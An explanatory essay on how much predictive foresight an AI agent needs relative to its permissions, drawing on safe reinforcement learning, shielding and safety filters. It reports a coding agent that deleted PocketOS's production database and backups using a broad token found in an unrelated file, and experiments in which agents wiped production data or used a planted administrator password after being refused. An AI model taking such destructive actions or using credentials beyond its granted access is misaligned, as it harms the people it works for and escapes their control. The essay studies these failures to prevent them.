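# How much foresight an AI agent needs for the reach of its actions

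## What are foresight and reach, and why should they match?

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and changes those surroundings. In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses the actions and carries them out by calling software tools that read files, run commands or send messages. The agent's foresight is its ability to predict what its actions will lead to. Its reach is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs and people. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Those who work on safe reinforcement learning (training agents by trial and error under safety constraints) ask how far ahead an agent must predict to stay safe, while security engineers ask which permissions a program should have. Both questions apply to an agent that can write code and run servers.

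### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and customer-record software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the assignment only as "a routine task in our staging environment" and does not quote the prompt. Staging is a copy of a system where engineers try out changes before customers see them. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token, a secret string that proves a program is authorized to make a request, and found one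 in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single delete request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's servers. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were stored on the same volume.

The credential was almost certainly a Railway token, since the founder, Crane, and the provider, Railway, both identify it as one and print the request that carried it. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Railway disputes that this is true of every token. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, lists four levels of access and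 places this token at the widest, with rights over everything in the account. Narrower tokens existed, though Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both sides agree that a token made for managing domains could also delete production storage.

Abdelwahab has the stronger argument about whether narrower tokens existed, but part of Crane's complaint still holds. Railway lists a project token limited to one environment in one project. That scope restricts which resources the token can access but doesn't specify what it can do to them. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token limited to the production environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

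The data came back. Crane first restored a three-month-old copy, while rental firms faced customers at the counter with no record of their bookings, and on 27 April announced that Railway had recovered the rest, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported. (What looks like the same case appears without a name in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), with the backups lost for good. The recovery contradicts that.)

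The loss followed immediately from the request, so a correct forecast of one step would have been enough to prevent it, provided that the agent, or some check on it, acted on the forecast. Part of the information needed was documented. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost*, Railway quotes its documentation as warning that the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data", and explains that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions from the dashboard. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, though a language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence about what produced the action.

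A credential limited to staging would have protected production whatever the agent predicted. The same wrong guess would have led to an error message or, at worst, the loss of a test volume. PocketOS had written rules against destructive commands, but *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) notes that nothing technical enforced the boundary around production. Railway's repair also reduces the agent's reach. Volume deletions through the programming interface now wait 48 hours, so one request can no longer cause an immediate permanent loss, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026).

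A single incident can't show how much either remedy helps in general. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran thousands of trials in which agents worked on synthetic company databases. In two of the tasks, the agent had to clean out or reset a staging area. For Valkey, an in-memory data store, each agent's prompt included a note that production was in database 0 and staging was in database 1. Every connection opens in database 0. In 23 trials, the agent wiped production by running the command that empties the current database without first switching to database 1. Using the note to predict one step ahead would have prevented each of these errors.

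The researchers then repeated the tasks with narrower accounts that could not empty a whole database. On Valkey, the number of trials that permanently lost original production rows fell from 48 of 432 to none. On PostgreSQL, a conventional relational database, 21 of 432 trials lost original rows with either account. The narrower PostgreSQL account could not drop or truncate tables, but it could still delete individual rows, and most of the losses came from statements it allowed. A narrower account helps when it blocks the operation that does the damage. The researchers added the count of original rows after seeing their first results. The main trials also used open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, much weaker than the one at PocketOS, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger agents. But the difference between the two databases comes from permissions, and would hold for any model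 that issued the same commands.

### An agent that tidies a test environment

In a smaller example, an LLM agent tidies a company's test environment, which runs next to the production system. The agent has three tools, for reading files, deleting storage and sending email. There are fifty files, six colleagues it can send a standard message to, and four storage volumes: *test-1*, *test-2*, *test-3* and *live*, which holds the customers' data. To keep the counting simple, the agent takes one action a day.

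The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which volumes exist, what they hold, which programs use them and which messages have been sent. The agent usually sees only part of it. For example, it might see a volume's name but not its contents.

The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can choose from in a given state. With no restrictions, the agent has 50 + 4 + 6 = 60 actions on the first day. A *permission* is a right to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as deleting *test-1*. If the administrator withholds permission to delete *live*, 59 actions remain.

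*Reach* includes more than the list of what the agent may delete. If one of the fifty files contains a token for the whole account, reading that file adds deleting *live* back to the agent's action space, although the administrator never granted that right. The agent could also email a colleague that *live* is obsolete, and the colleague could then delete it.

PocketOS lost its database through a token in a file, and agents in experiments have also used credentials they came across. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in an application table. Agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. The overall rate was low, but most agents never saw the password. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. Agents probably find credentials more easily outside the laboratory. Ganesan (2026) observes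 in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents generally inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, including SSH keys, cloud profiles and access tokens. This risk explains the appeal of least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs.

A *world model* is whatever the agent or its monitor uses to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is p(s′ | s, a), and the world model's estimate of it is p̂(s′ | s, a). The estimate may come from a simulator, a trained network, or just a language model's prediction of what a command will do.

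The *prediction horizon*, h, is the number of steps ahead for which the agent or monitor predicts consequences. With a horizon of one, it predicts the state that follows an action and checks that state for harm. With a horizon of two, it also predicts what could follow each possible next action, and so on. If the agent can choose one of sixty actions each day, there are 60² = 3,600 possible two-day sequences and 60⁵ = 777,600,000 five-day sequences. A sensible planner would skip most of these, but the number still grows steeply with the horizon. Shortening the agent's reach reduces the computation needed for any given horizon. If the tidying needs only ten of the sixty actions and the administrator removes the rest, the number of five-day sequences falls to 10⁵ = 100,000.

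### Three things that "more foresight" can mean

People who want an agent to have more foresight often mean that it should look more steps ahead. Suppose that *test-2* holds settings which a release program copies to production every Friday. The agent deletes *test-2* on Monday. Nothing goes wrong on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and on Friday production starts up without its settings, four steps after the deletion. A check with a horizon of three approves the deletion and a check with a horizon of four rejects it. (For some systems there is a definite number of steps that suffices, the required horizon H*.)

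More foresight can also mean modelling more of the world. If the world model omits the programs that read from *test-2*, the agent's predictions will leave out the release program, and extending the horizon from one to forty won't help.

It can also mean modelling the same things more accurately. The world model may include the release program but wrongly have it reading from *test-3*. Kaya and colleagues recount a real case from February 2026. A coding agent working for DataTalks.Club used the infrastructure tool Terraform to remove resources, relying on an out-of-date state file, which is Terraform's record of what exists. The agent deleted the production database and its automated snapshots.

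A lack of breadth is not always distinct from inaccuracy, since anything missing from a world model eventually causes a wrong prediction. But fixing an inaccurate model requires better data about things it already tracks, while fixing a narrow one requires inputs it has never had, which someone must first think of.

A longer horizon would not have helped at PocketOS, because a single step caused the harm. If the agent's own explanation is right, its prediction was inaccurate, since it wrongly expected the deletion to affect only staging. The prediction may also have lacked breadth, since the backups on the volume disappeared from view along with the data and the explanation never mentions them. Abdelwahab similarly writes that an agent often lacks the distinction between production and staging or "has a model of it that's wrong". Railway has an interest in that reading because it places responsibility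 on the agent, but the request itself is consistent with it.

A *screening horizon* is how far ahead an agent or monitor predicts in order to reject actions. An *optimisation horizon* is how far ahead outcomes count towards the agent's goal. A longer screening horizon gives more grounds for rejecting an action, whereas a longer optimisation horizon gives the agent reasons to act now for the sake of distant results, which can itself be dangerous.

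### The question in exact terms

Suppose the tidying agent holds a token that can delete *live*, and it has a new test volume to delete on each of 200 working days a year. Each day there is a 1% chance, independent of the other days, that it mistakes *live* for a test volume and deletes it. The chance of getting through the year without deleting *live* is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To bring the yearly chance of deleting *live* below 1%, the daily error rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000. If the token covers only the test environment instead, the error rate can stay at 1%, and the company sees about two refused requests a year.

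The same world model is thus good enough for one credential and far from adequate for the other, which is the basic reason to match foresight to reach. Narrow credentials and better predictors both have drawbacks, although it would be simpler to give every agent the narrowest credential and the best predictor available. On ordinary tasks where Kaya and colleagues could measure the effect, the restricted accounts they tested lowered the success rate only a little, by at most nine percentage points, but the accounts also blocked changes to the structure of the database that one task had asked for. Prediction takes computing time and information, and some of the information may not exist when the agent has to act.

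For a given set of actions, is there a minimum depth and accuracy of prediction that makes it safe for an agent to have them? Suppose the agent's permissions are fixed, and δ is the probability of serious harm we will tolerate over the period it runs. The agent, or its monitor, rejects every action for which its world model predicts harm within h steps, and the model has a probability ε of getting a step wrong. Is there a smallest h, and a largest ε, that keep the total probability of harm below δ?

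By the earlier calculation, deleting *live* requires a horizon of one and, if δ is 1% over 200 deletions, an error rate of one in 20,000. Deleting *test-2* requires a horizon of at least four, and no level of accuracy is enough unless the model includes the release program. It is much less clear that any finite horizon is long enough for sending email, because a colleague may act on a message months after reading it. If none is, better prediction cannot make the permission safe, and the company has to restrict what the agent can send, or to whom.

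## How far ahead must an agent look to avoid harm it cannot undo?

An agent must look far enough ahead to foresee harm while it can still avoid it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the most direct formal version of this idea. An engineer lists the states that count as *safety violations*, such as a car touching a pedestrian. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. The remaining states are safe.

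An agent must look far enough ahead to reject actions that make later harm unavoidable, as well as those that cause harm on the next step. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with three states. From the starting state, a controller can stay put or move to a second state. The second state is harmless in itself, so a one-step check allows the move, but it leads to harm whatever the controller does next.

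Thomas and colleagues assume that, from any irrecoverable state, a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does. A perfect forecast of that length would therefore reveal every irrecoverable state. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption, because without it safe control would require perfect knowledge of how the world responds to actions over arbitrarily long horizons.

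H* is counted from the irrecoverable state, so a check that runs before the action needs a horizon one step longer. After the tidying agent deletes *test-2* on Monday, Friday's failure is three steps away, so H* is 3 and the check needs a horizon of 4.

### The braking car

Thomas and colleagues illustrate H* with a car whose driver can only accelerate or brake. A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds and v²/2b metres to stop. At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², that is 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 26 metres ahead, immediate full braking avoids a collision. If the pedestrian is only 24 metres ahead, the car will hit them within 2.5 seconds whatever the driver does, because anything short of full braking only makes the collision happen sooner. The required horizon is therefore the stopping time, which makes H* 25 steps if the agent makes a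 decision every tenth of a second.

At 40 m/s the same car needs 5 seconds and 100 metres to stop, so H* doubles to 50 steps, and the agent has to perceive four times as much road. Better brakes reduce H*. If the car can decelerate at 10 m/s², it stops from 40 m/s in 4 seconds.

*Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the same ratio in a rule for drones. The rule calculates how much time a drone needs for each conflict with another drone, and one of its two terms is the drone's top speed divided by its maximum control input.

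### How large a penalty has to be

Foreseeing harm is only useful if the agent then prefers to avoid it. Thomas and colleagues create this preference through the rewards. An agent that commits a violation stays in the violating state and receives −C at every later step, so C must be large enough to make the agent prefer avoiding the violation.

Suppose that each ordinary step earns between r_min and r_max, and that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H* steps and −C forever after, which is worth

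[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. At worst, it earns r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The agent prefers the safe action whenever

r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H* < r_min,

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H* is 10, 1.73 if H* is 100 and 151 if H* is 500. The agent pays C at every step after the violation, so the total charge is a hundred times larger, or about 15,100 in the last case. An endless run of perfect rewards is worth 100. (The proof counts H* steps from the action, whereas the assumption counts them from the state that the action produces. Allowing for the extra step changes γ^H* to γ^(H*+1) and raises the first figure from 0.106 to 0.117.)

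Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) derive a similar result in *Safe Value Functions*. They show that the required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the agent's own time scale. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps away, so for H* = 100 the formula requires a C of about 37,600. In their example, a robot receives negative rewards while it drives along a shelf and positive rewards while it falls off, so a longer fall requires a larger penalty for hitting the floor. They recommend penalizing the earlier of two causally linked failures, which for the robot means leaving the shelf.

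### When the model is uncertain

The derivation assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. To cover a learned model, Thomas and colleagues let the model return a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a), and call the model *calibrated* if the set always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set and assumes that it will act as well as possible afterwards:

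Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

This pessimistic value can't exceed the action's true value, because the true next state is always in the set. If C satisfies the condition above, every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), so any action whose pessimistic value reaches that threshold is safe. Therefore, as the theorem states, if at least one action reaches the threshold, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe.

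Suppose the car's model can only place the brakes' deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s². The pessimistic agent plans for 6, so from 20 m/s it expects to need 3.3 seconds and 33 metres to stop. It treats hitting a pedestrian 30 metres ahead as unavoidable, although the real brakes may be good enough, and it needs a longer forecast than an agent that knows how well its brakes work. If the model's range includes complete brake failure, no action passes the test when there is an obstacle ahead, and the theorem gives no guidance. Thomas and colleagues expect the same to happen in states far from the training data, where a calibrated model has to return very large sets.

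The agent doesn't have to run the whole forecast when it decides. Tan and colleagues train a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state, and give the agent a reward of 1 for every step without a violation. With γ = 0.99, a safe state is worth 100. A state ten steps from certain harm is worth 9.6, which is easy to tell from 100, but a state 500 steps away is worth 99.3. A one-step check is enough in principle, but only if the trained value function is accurate enough to separate 99.3 from 100. A large H* still takes a lot of work, but that work happens during training.

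### What a new action does to H*

An agent with more actions does not necessarily need a longer horizon, as the tidying agent shows. Suppose that nobody else intervenes, that the deleted settings have no backup and that the agent takes one action per working day. After Monday's deletion, the agent passes through three irrecoverable states, on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, before production fails on Friday. Each later row of the table adds one permission to this starting point.

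| Permission added | Irrecoverable states | H* |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | 3 |
| Restore *test-2* from a new backup, until Wednesday | Thursday | 1 |
| Postpone the release by a week, once | The same days, and those of the following week | 8 |
| Delete *test-3*, which a billing program reads up to 20 working days later | The original three, and up to 19 working days before billing | 19 |

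Being able to restore the volume shortens the horizon because the agent can still recover on Wednesday. Railway's 48-hour wait before a volume disappears helps for the same reason. Postponing the release lengthens the horizon, because production still fails but only a longer forecast would show it. Massiani and colleagues observe that a long time to failure indicates that some way of acting can delay an inevitable failure. Permission to delete *test-3* adds another way to cause harm, with its own, longer delay.

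If the agent could postpone the release without limit, it could do so every week forever. Production would then never have to fail, so no state would count as irrecoverable under the definition. An engineer who considers endless postponement a failure has to add it to the list of violations.

If the agent loses permission to delete *test-2*, the three irrecoverable states remain in the graph, but the agent can no longer reach them. Strictly, they still count toward H*, but in practice only the states the agent can reach matter.

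The number of safe actions open to an agent measures its room for error, not how far ahead it must look. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that agents with a bonus for varied behaviour steer away from states where few safe actions remain, and that they cope better when noise disturbs their actions.

### From simulated robots to coding agents

Thomas and colleagues turned their ideas into an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It trains several neural networks to predict what happens next, uses them to generate short continuations from states the agent has visited, and trains the agent on both real and generated experience with the penalty from the formula. They tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah,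 touching the ground with its head. In five runs per method, SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four safety methods that do not learn a model, with a fraction of their violations. Larger values of C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

Thomas and colleagues did not measure H* for any of the robots, so their experiments provide little information about it. They tried horizons of 5 and 10, found 10 slightly better and used it throughout, but the robots still fell during training. The program also departs from the theorem by averaging over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst one. Taking the worst one had worked less well, probably because it discouraged exploration. SMBPO's learning rule also includes a bonus for random behaviour. Massiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that with such a bonus no finite penalty reproduces the safety constraint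 exactly, although a large enough one makes the agent's most likely action the right one.

Later work has kept the idea of a required horizon but usually lets the user set its length. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for h steps with high enough probability, where the user chooses h. If h is too small, the shield will approve an action that leads to certain harm after h + 1 steps.

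Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, suggest raising the horizon H* until the agent reaches the desired level of safety, or deriving it from knowledge of the environment. Trial and error is reasonable in a simulator, but elsewhere it takes an accident to discover that H* is too short. Their theorems also require a more accurate model and more data as H* grows. If ε′ is the extra risk that errors in the model may add, the model's predicted probabilities may be wrong by at most ε′/H* at each step. For an ε′ of 1%, that allows an error of 0.1% per step when H* is 10 and 0.01% when H* is 100. The data required for each state and action grows with the square of H*, so an H* of 100 requires a hundred times as much data as an H* of 10.

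In small test environments, Goodall and Belardinelli's agents met their safety targets in almost all cases, with most of the exceptions in larger environments. They also tested an agent in the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which limited how long after a pickup a violation could appear. Their agent earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and kept the violation rate low.

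Tests on physical machines suggest the right horizon is hard to guess in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested a small vehicle that followed curved paths while a monitor predicted its position. Simulation had pointed to a horizon of ten steps, but on the real vehicle ten steps broke the safety limit in one configuration on two of the three curves. A horizon of one broke it in every configuration, and only fifteen kept the vehicle within the limit throughout. A driving monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reacted too late with horizons of one and two. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) planned 10, 20 and 30 steps ahead for a simulated robot and could certify most of the ten-step plans as safe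 at every step. The certificate applies to the learned model, so the robot can still hit something if the model is wrong.

For LLM agents, the closest measurement comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. They rebuilt the state after many of the steps and restarted the agent repeatedly from each rebuilt state. They define the *point of no return* as the first step from which they could show, with 95% confidence at each point they tested, that the chance of success stayed below 15%.

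In 47 failed runs of an agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B, the most damaging step came a median of 28% of the way through. It was usually an ordinary step, such as reading a file that led the agent to a wrong diagnosis. The point of no return came a median of six steps later. The agent's runs averaged 61 steps, so a run of that length would have had about 40 steps left after the most damaging one.

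Shen and colleagues measured failure to complete a task, which is usually much less serious than deleting a database. Their point of no return also depends on the agent and how many steps it has left, whereas an irrecoverable state is one that no course of action can undo. A better programmer might have rescued many of those runs. But for a monitor that has to decide when to stop a particular agent, that agent's own prospects are the useful measure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a robot and counts an alarm as actionable only if it comes before the point of no return.

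### When the outcome depends on chance

Thomas and colleagues' proofs assume that every action has one definite result. If chance plays a part, a state with a 99.9% probability of disaster does not count as irrecoverable, because the disaster might still be avoided by luck, and H* does not cover it. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) applies the definition and the penalty formula to random transitions and has the same gap.

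In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a fix. They call an action p-irrecoverable if the probability of harm is at least p even with the best later behaviour, and they assume that harm then appears within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting condition on C makes sense only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they note that q can't exceed p, and since γ is below 1, the two requirements contradict each other. The contradiction reflects a real difficulty, because an action with a risk just below p is almost as dangerous as one with a risk just above it, and no penalty can reliably separate them if the riskier one earns more reward.

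The repair does work when safe actions are much less risky than the others. With the earlier rewards and discount factor, if safe actions carry a risk below 1% and all others lead to harm within ten steps at least 90% of the time, C must exceed about 0.23, roughly twice the deterministic figure. *ROSARL* (2023) likewise finds that in a random environment the penalty depends on how much control the agent has over where it ends up. Massiani and colleagues (2021) go further, arguing that penalties alone are unsuited to tasks that tolerate a small risk, because the penalty that makes the right policy optimal can make unsafe policies equally good.

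### What H* would be for a leaked file

H* also depends on the engineer's list of violations. For a car or a walking robot the list is short, and sensors can often measure how close the next violation is. A company can put "the production volume is gone" on the list for its coding agent, but it can't list everything that might go wrong with an email. A forecast of any length will miss a harm that isn't on the list.

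Even with a complete list, the harm might surface arbitrarily late, though sometimes this is only an artefact of the model. Massiani and colleagues point out that standard smooth equations for a walking robot allow one that can no longer avoid falling to take infinitely many steps before it falls. But numerical studies and experience with real robots indicate that if a robot can avoid falling, it can stop within two steps. For physical systems like these, a finite H* is a reasonable assumption.

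A leaked file is a harder case. Suppose the tidying agent emails a list of customers to a stranger, and the harm on the engineer's list is fraud against those customers. The agent can't recall the file. The stranger might use it tomorrow, in five years or never, so fraud is not inevitable and the state is not irrecoverable in the strict sense. If the chance of fraud is 0.1% a day, the risk is 3% in a 30-day forecast and 31% in a one-year forecast. The forecast has to cover about 3,000 days, or eight years, to capture 95% of the eventual risk.

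Goodall and Belardinelli's version of H* requires less foresight here, because the forecast only has to run until the accumulated risk crosses the limit. With a limit of 1%, an eleven-day forecast is enough to reject the email. This depends on knowing the daily rate, which nobody does, and on the risk starting immediately. If the file is encrypted and the stranger keeps it until someone can break the encryption, the first ten years of the forecast may show no harm.

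The company can avoid the problem by penalizing the earlier event, as Massiani and colleagues advise. If the disclosure itself counts as the violation, the harm occurs when the agent sends the email, so a one-step forecast is long enough. The check no longer requires a prediction of what a stranger will do in eight years, but it does require information about which files are confidential and who is allowed to receive them.

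## Can a guaranteed fallback replace a longer forecast?

One step of foresight was enough for the confidential email because not sending it was always a harmless alternative. Shielding is a general method for using such alternatives. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the state that would follow and allows the action only if it can show that state to be safe. Otherwise it substitutes an action from a fallback policy, which is known to keep the system safe if it starts in one of a known set of states. Goodall and Belardinelli trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, an older engineering design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complicated one.

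### Why one step can be enough

Let R be a set of states that contains no violations, and from which the fallback's action always leads to another state in R. Suppose the system is in R and the agent proposes an action. If the predicted next state is in R, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback. Either way, the system stays in R. The same is true at every later step, so a system that starts in R is safe forever. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) uses this induction to prove its agents safe. The shield predicts only one step at a time, but each prediction has to be correct for the proof to hold.

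For the braking car, the fallback is to brake as hard as possible, and R contains every state in which the pedestrian is at least the stopping distance away, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s. Suppose the pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead, and every tenth of a second the agent proposes to hold its speed. The first step would leave the car 28 metres away and the second 26, so the shield allows both. The third would leave it 24 metres away, so the shield brakes instead, and the car stops one metre from the pedestrian. Without a fallback, the same car needed a forecast of 25 steps.

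The shield still relies on a long forecast, because an engineer had to predict the whole braking manoeuvre beforehand to work out the formula for the stopping distance. If the road is wet and the brakes manage 6 m/s² instead of the expected 8, the shield still lets the car come within 26 metres of the pedestrian before braking. The car then hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s, even though every prediction up to the moment of braking was accurate.

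The tidying agent's simplest fallback is to do nothing. R then contains the states from which production keeps running if the agent does nothing more. Deleting *test-2* takes the system out of R immediately, so a one-step check rejects the deletion on Monday, while a plain forecast would have to look ahead to Friday to reject it. But the shield's model must still include the release program, so a fallback shortens the horizon without reducing how much of the world has to be modeled.

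### Computing the safe set in advance

Researchers introduced shields in 2015, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), and computed R by solving a game. An engineer supplies a safety rule and an abstract model with a finite number of states, in which the agent chooses actions and the environment determines their outcomes. A program removes every state that violates the rule. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the system into a removed state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the largest possible R, and the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system in R.

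In the *test-2* example, the first pass removes Thursday, the second removes Wednesday and the third removes Tuesday. A fourth pass changes nothing. H* is the number of passes that remove something, and nobody had to know it beforehand.

This classical method gives the strongest guarantee and needs the most knowledge. Banerjee and colleagues note that an early shield for reinforcement learning worked only with discrete states and actions because it required so much computation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) packages the method for small grid worlds. Its program calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides actions above a chosen risk threshold from the agent. In a world where the agent could slip into lava, shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% left only a few violations. An unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava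 throughout training.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the classical method to LLM agents that follow company procedure manuals. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, and a program solves the resulting game. The shield then blocks any tool call that would leave no compliant way to finish the task. In the paper's travel example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights of under 500 km. If the agent tries to book first, the shield blocks the call and returns advice to check the distance. On three benchmarks covering eight kinds of work, small open models with the shield followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it. However, the guarantee applies to the translated rules, and the translation may have missed something in the manual.

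### Testing the fallback while the agent runs

When the full game is too large to solve, a shield can test individual states as they come up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) does this for robots whose movements a simulator can predict exactly. The engineer supplies a fallback policy and a small set of safe states, such as standing still. For each proposed action, the shield predicts the next state and simulates the fallback from there for N steps. It allows the action if the simulated robot stays safe and reaches one of the supplied states.

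Too small an N only makes the car slow, whereas a plain forecast that is too short lets it hit someone. Suppose standing still is the only state the car's engineer has declared safe. With N = 10, the shield can approve only speeds from which the car can stop within a second, which limits it to 8 m/s. With N = 25, the limit rises to 20 m/s. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, notes more generally that N does not affect the safety proof. It changes the computing time and how restrictive the shield is, and beyond a certain length a larger N makes no significant difference.

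The proof does depend on accuracy, because Goodall's shield learns the system's dynamics from data and can only establish that an action is safe with high probability. The small risks add up, so with a tolerance of one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of avoiding any violation over 1,000 steps is 90%. In simulated control tasks, the shield prevented every violation once its model was accurate, but some occurred early in training.

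*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a similar method from control engineering, called a predictive safety filter. The filter searches for an N-step plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one and which ends in a *terminal safe set*, where a known controller can take over. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one, so it always has a way back to safety. Because it considers many escape routes instead of a single fallback policy, it can also approve more actions.

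Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter with N = 20 on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright without overshooting by more than five degrees. The terminal set contained states in which the pendulum hangs almost still near the bottom, where applying no force is safe. The pendulum learned to swing up in eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without a violation. To allow for errors in its learned model, the filter narrows the limits further at each step of a plan, so a longer plan gives more freedom only while the model is accurate enough to support it. With the pendulum's settings, the limits at the twentieth step are 62% of their true size, and by the same formula a 58-step plan has no room left.

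### Better fallbacks through planning

A fallback that only keeps the system safe can prevent the agent from completing its task. Banerjee and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal inside two rotating rings, each with a small opening. When the shield intervened as a robot tried to enter, the safety-only fallback pushed the robot back outside, and most robots never got past the first ring.

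The dynamic version of the shield still uses the plain fallback to judge whether a state is recoverable. When it rejects a proposed action, it searches n steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions that stays within the recoverable states. The reward it maximizes includes a learned estimate of the reward beyond those n steps. If the search fails, the shield uses the plain fallback, so n affects only performance.

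Banerjee and colleagues define *recovery regret* as the average reward lost by taking the shield's replacement actions instead of the best possible actions from the same states. They prove that with a thorough enough search, this regret is at most proportional to γⁿ, because any error in the learned estimate counts only after n steps of discounting. The bound can shrink slowly as n increases. With γ = 0.99, five steps of planning reduce it by 5%, and halving it takes 69 steps. The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with n.

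In practice, a short search was enough. With n = 5, the dynamic shield intervened 76% less often than the plain one across eight tasks with moving obstacles. (The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1 interventions per episode, but its results for the eight tasks average 21 and 90, which fits the 76%.) In the hardest version of the ring task, for a robot that could accelerate in any direction, the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. Planning one step ahead didn't work, but agents with longer horizons eventually performed equally well, regardless of the horizon's length. These results relied on a perfect model of an environment with no randomness.

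### Shields without a guaranteed fallback

Many systems have no fallback that is proven safe. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built a shield that relies on foresight alone. It uses the game emulator as an exact simulator to search for a safe path of fixed length from each proposed action. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so a five-step search may have to cover 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, paths. The shield usually checks far fewer because it tries the agent's own choices first.

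The published study checked six trained agents against 42 safety properties in 31 games. All six violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 held for every agent. The shield fixed every *shallow* property, meaning one whose violations always result from an action in the last ten frames. In *Assault*, for instance, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, which the player can always avoid by not firing.

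The results for the other properties were much weaker. In Giacobbe and Kroening's longer preprint of the study, which counts 43 properties, one agent failed 26 of them in every run, with and without a five-step shield. Another failed 21. In *Bowling*, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins. The induction argument doesn't apply to this shield, because a safe five-step path can end in a state with no safe sixth step. When the shield finds no safe path, it lets the agent take the action it had already chosen.

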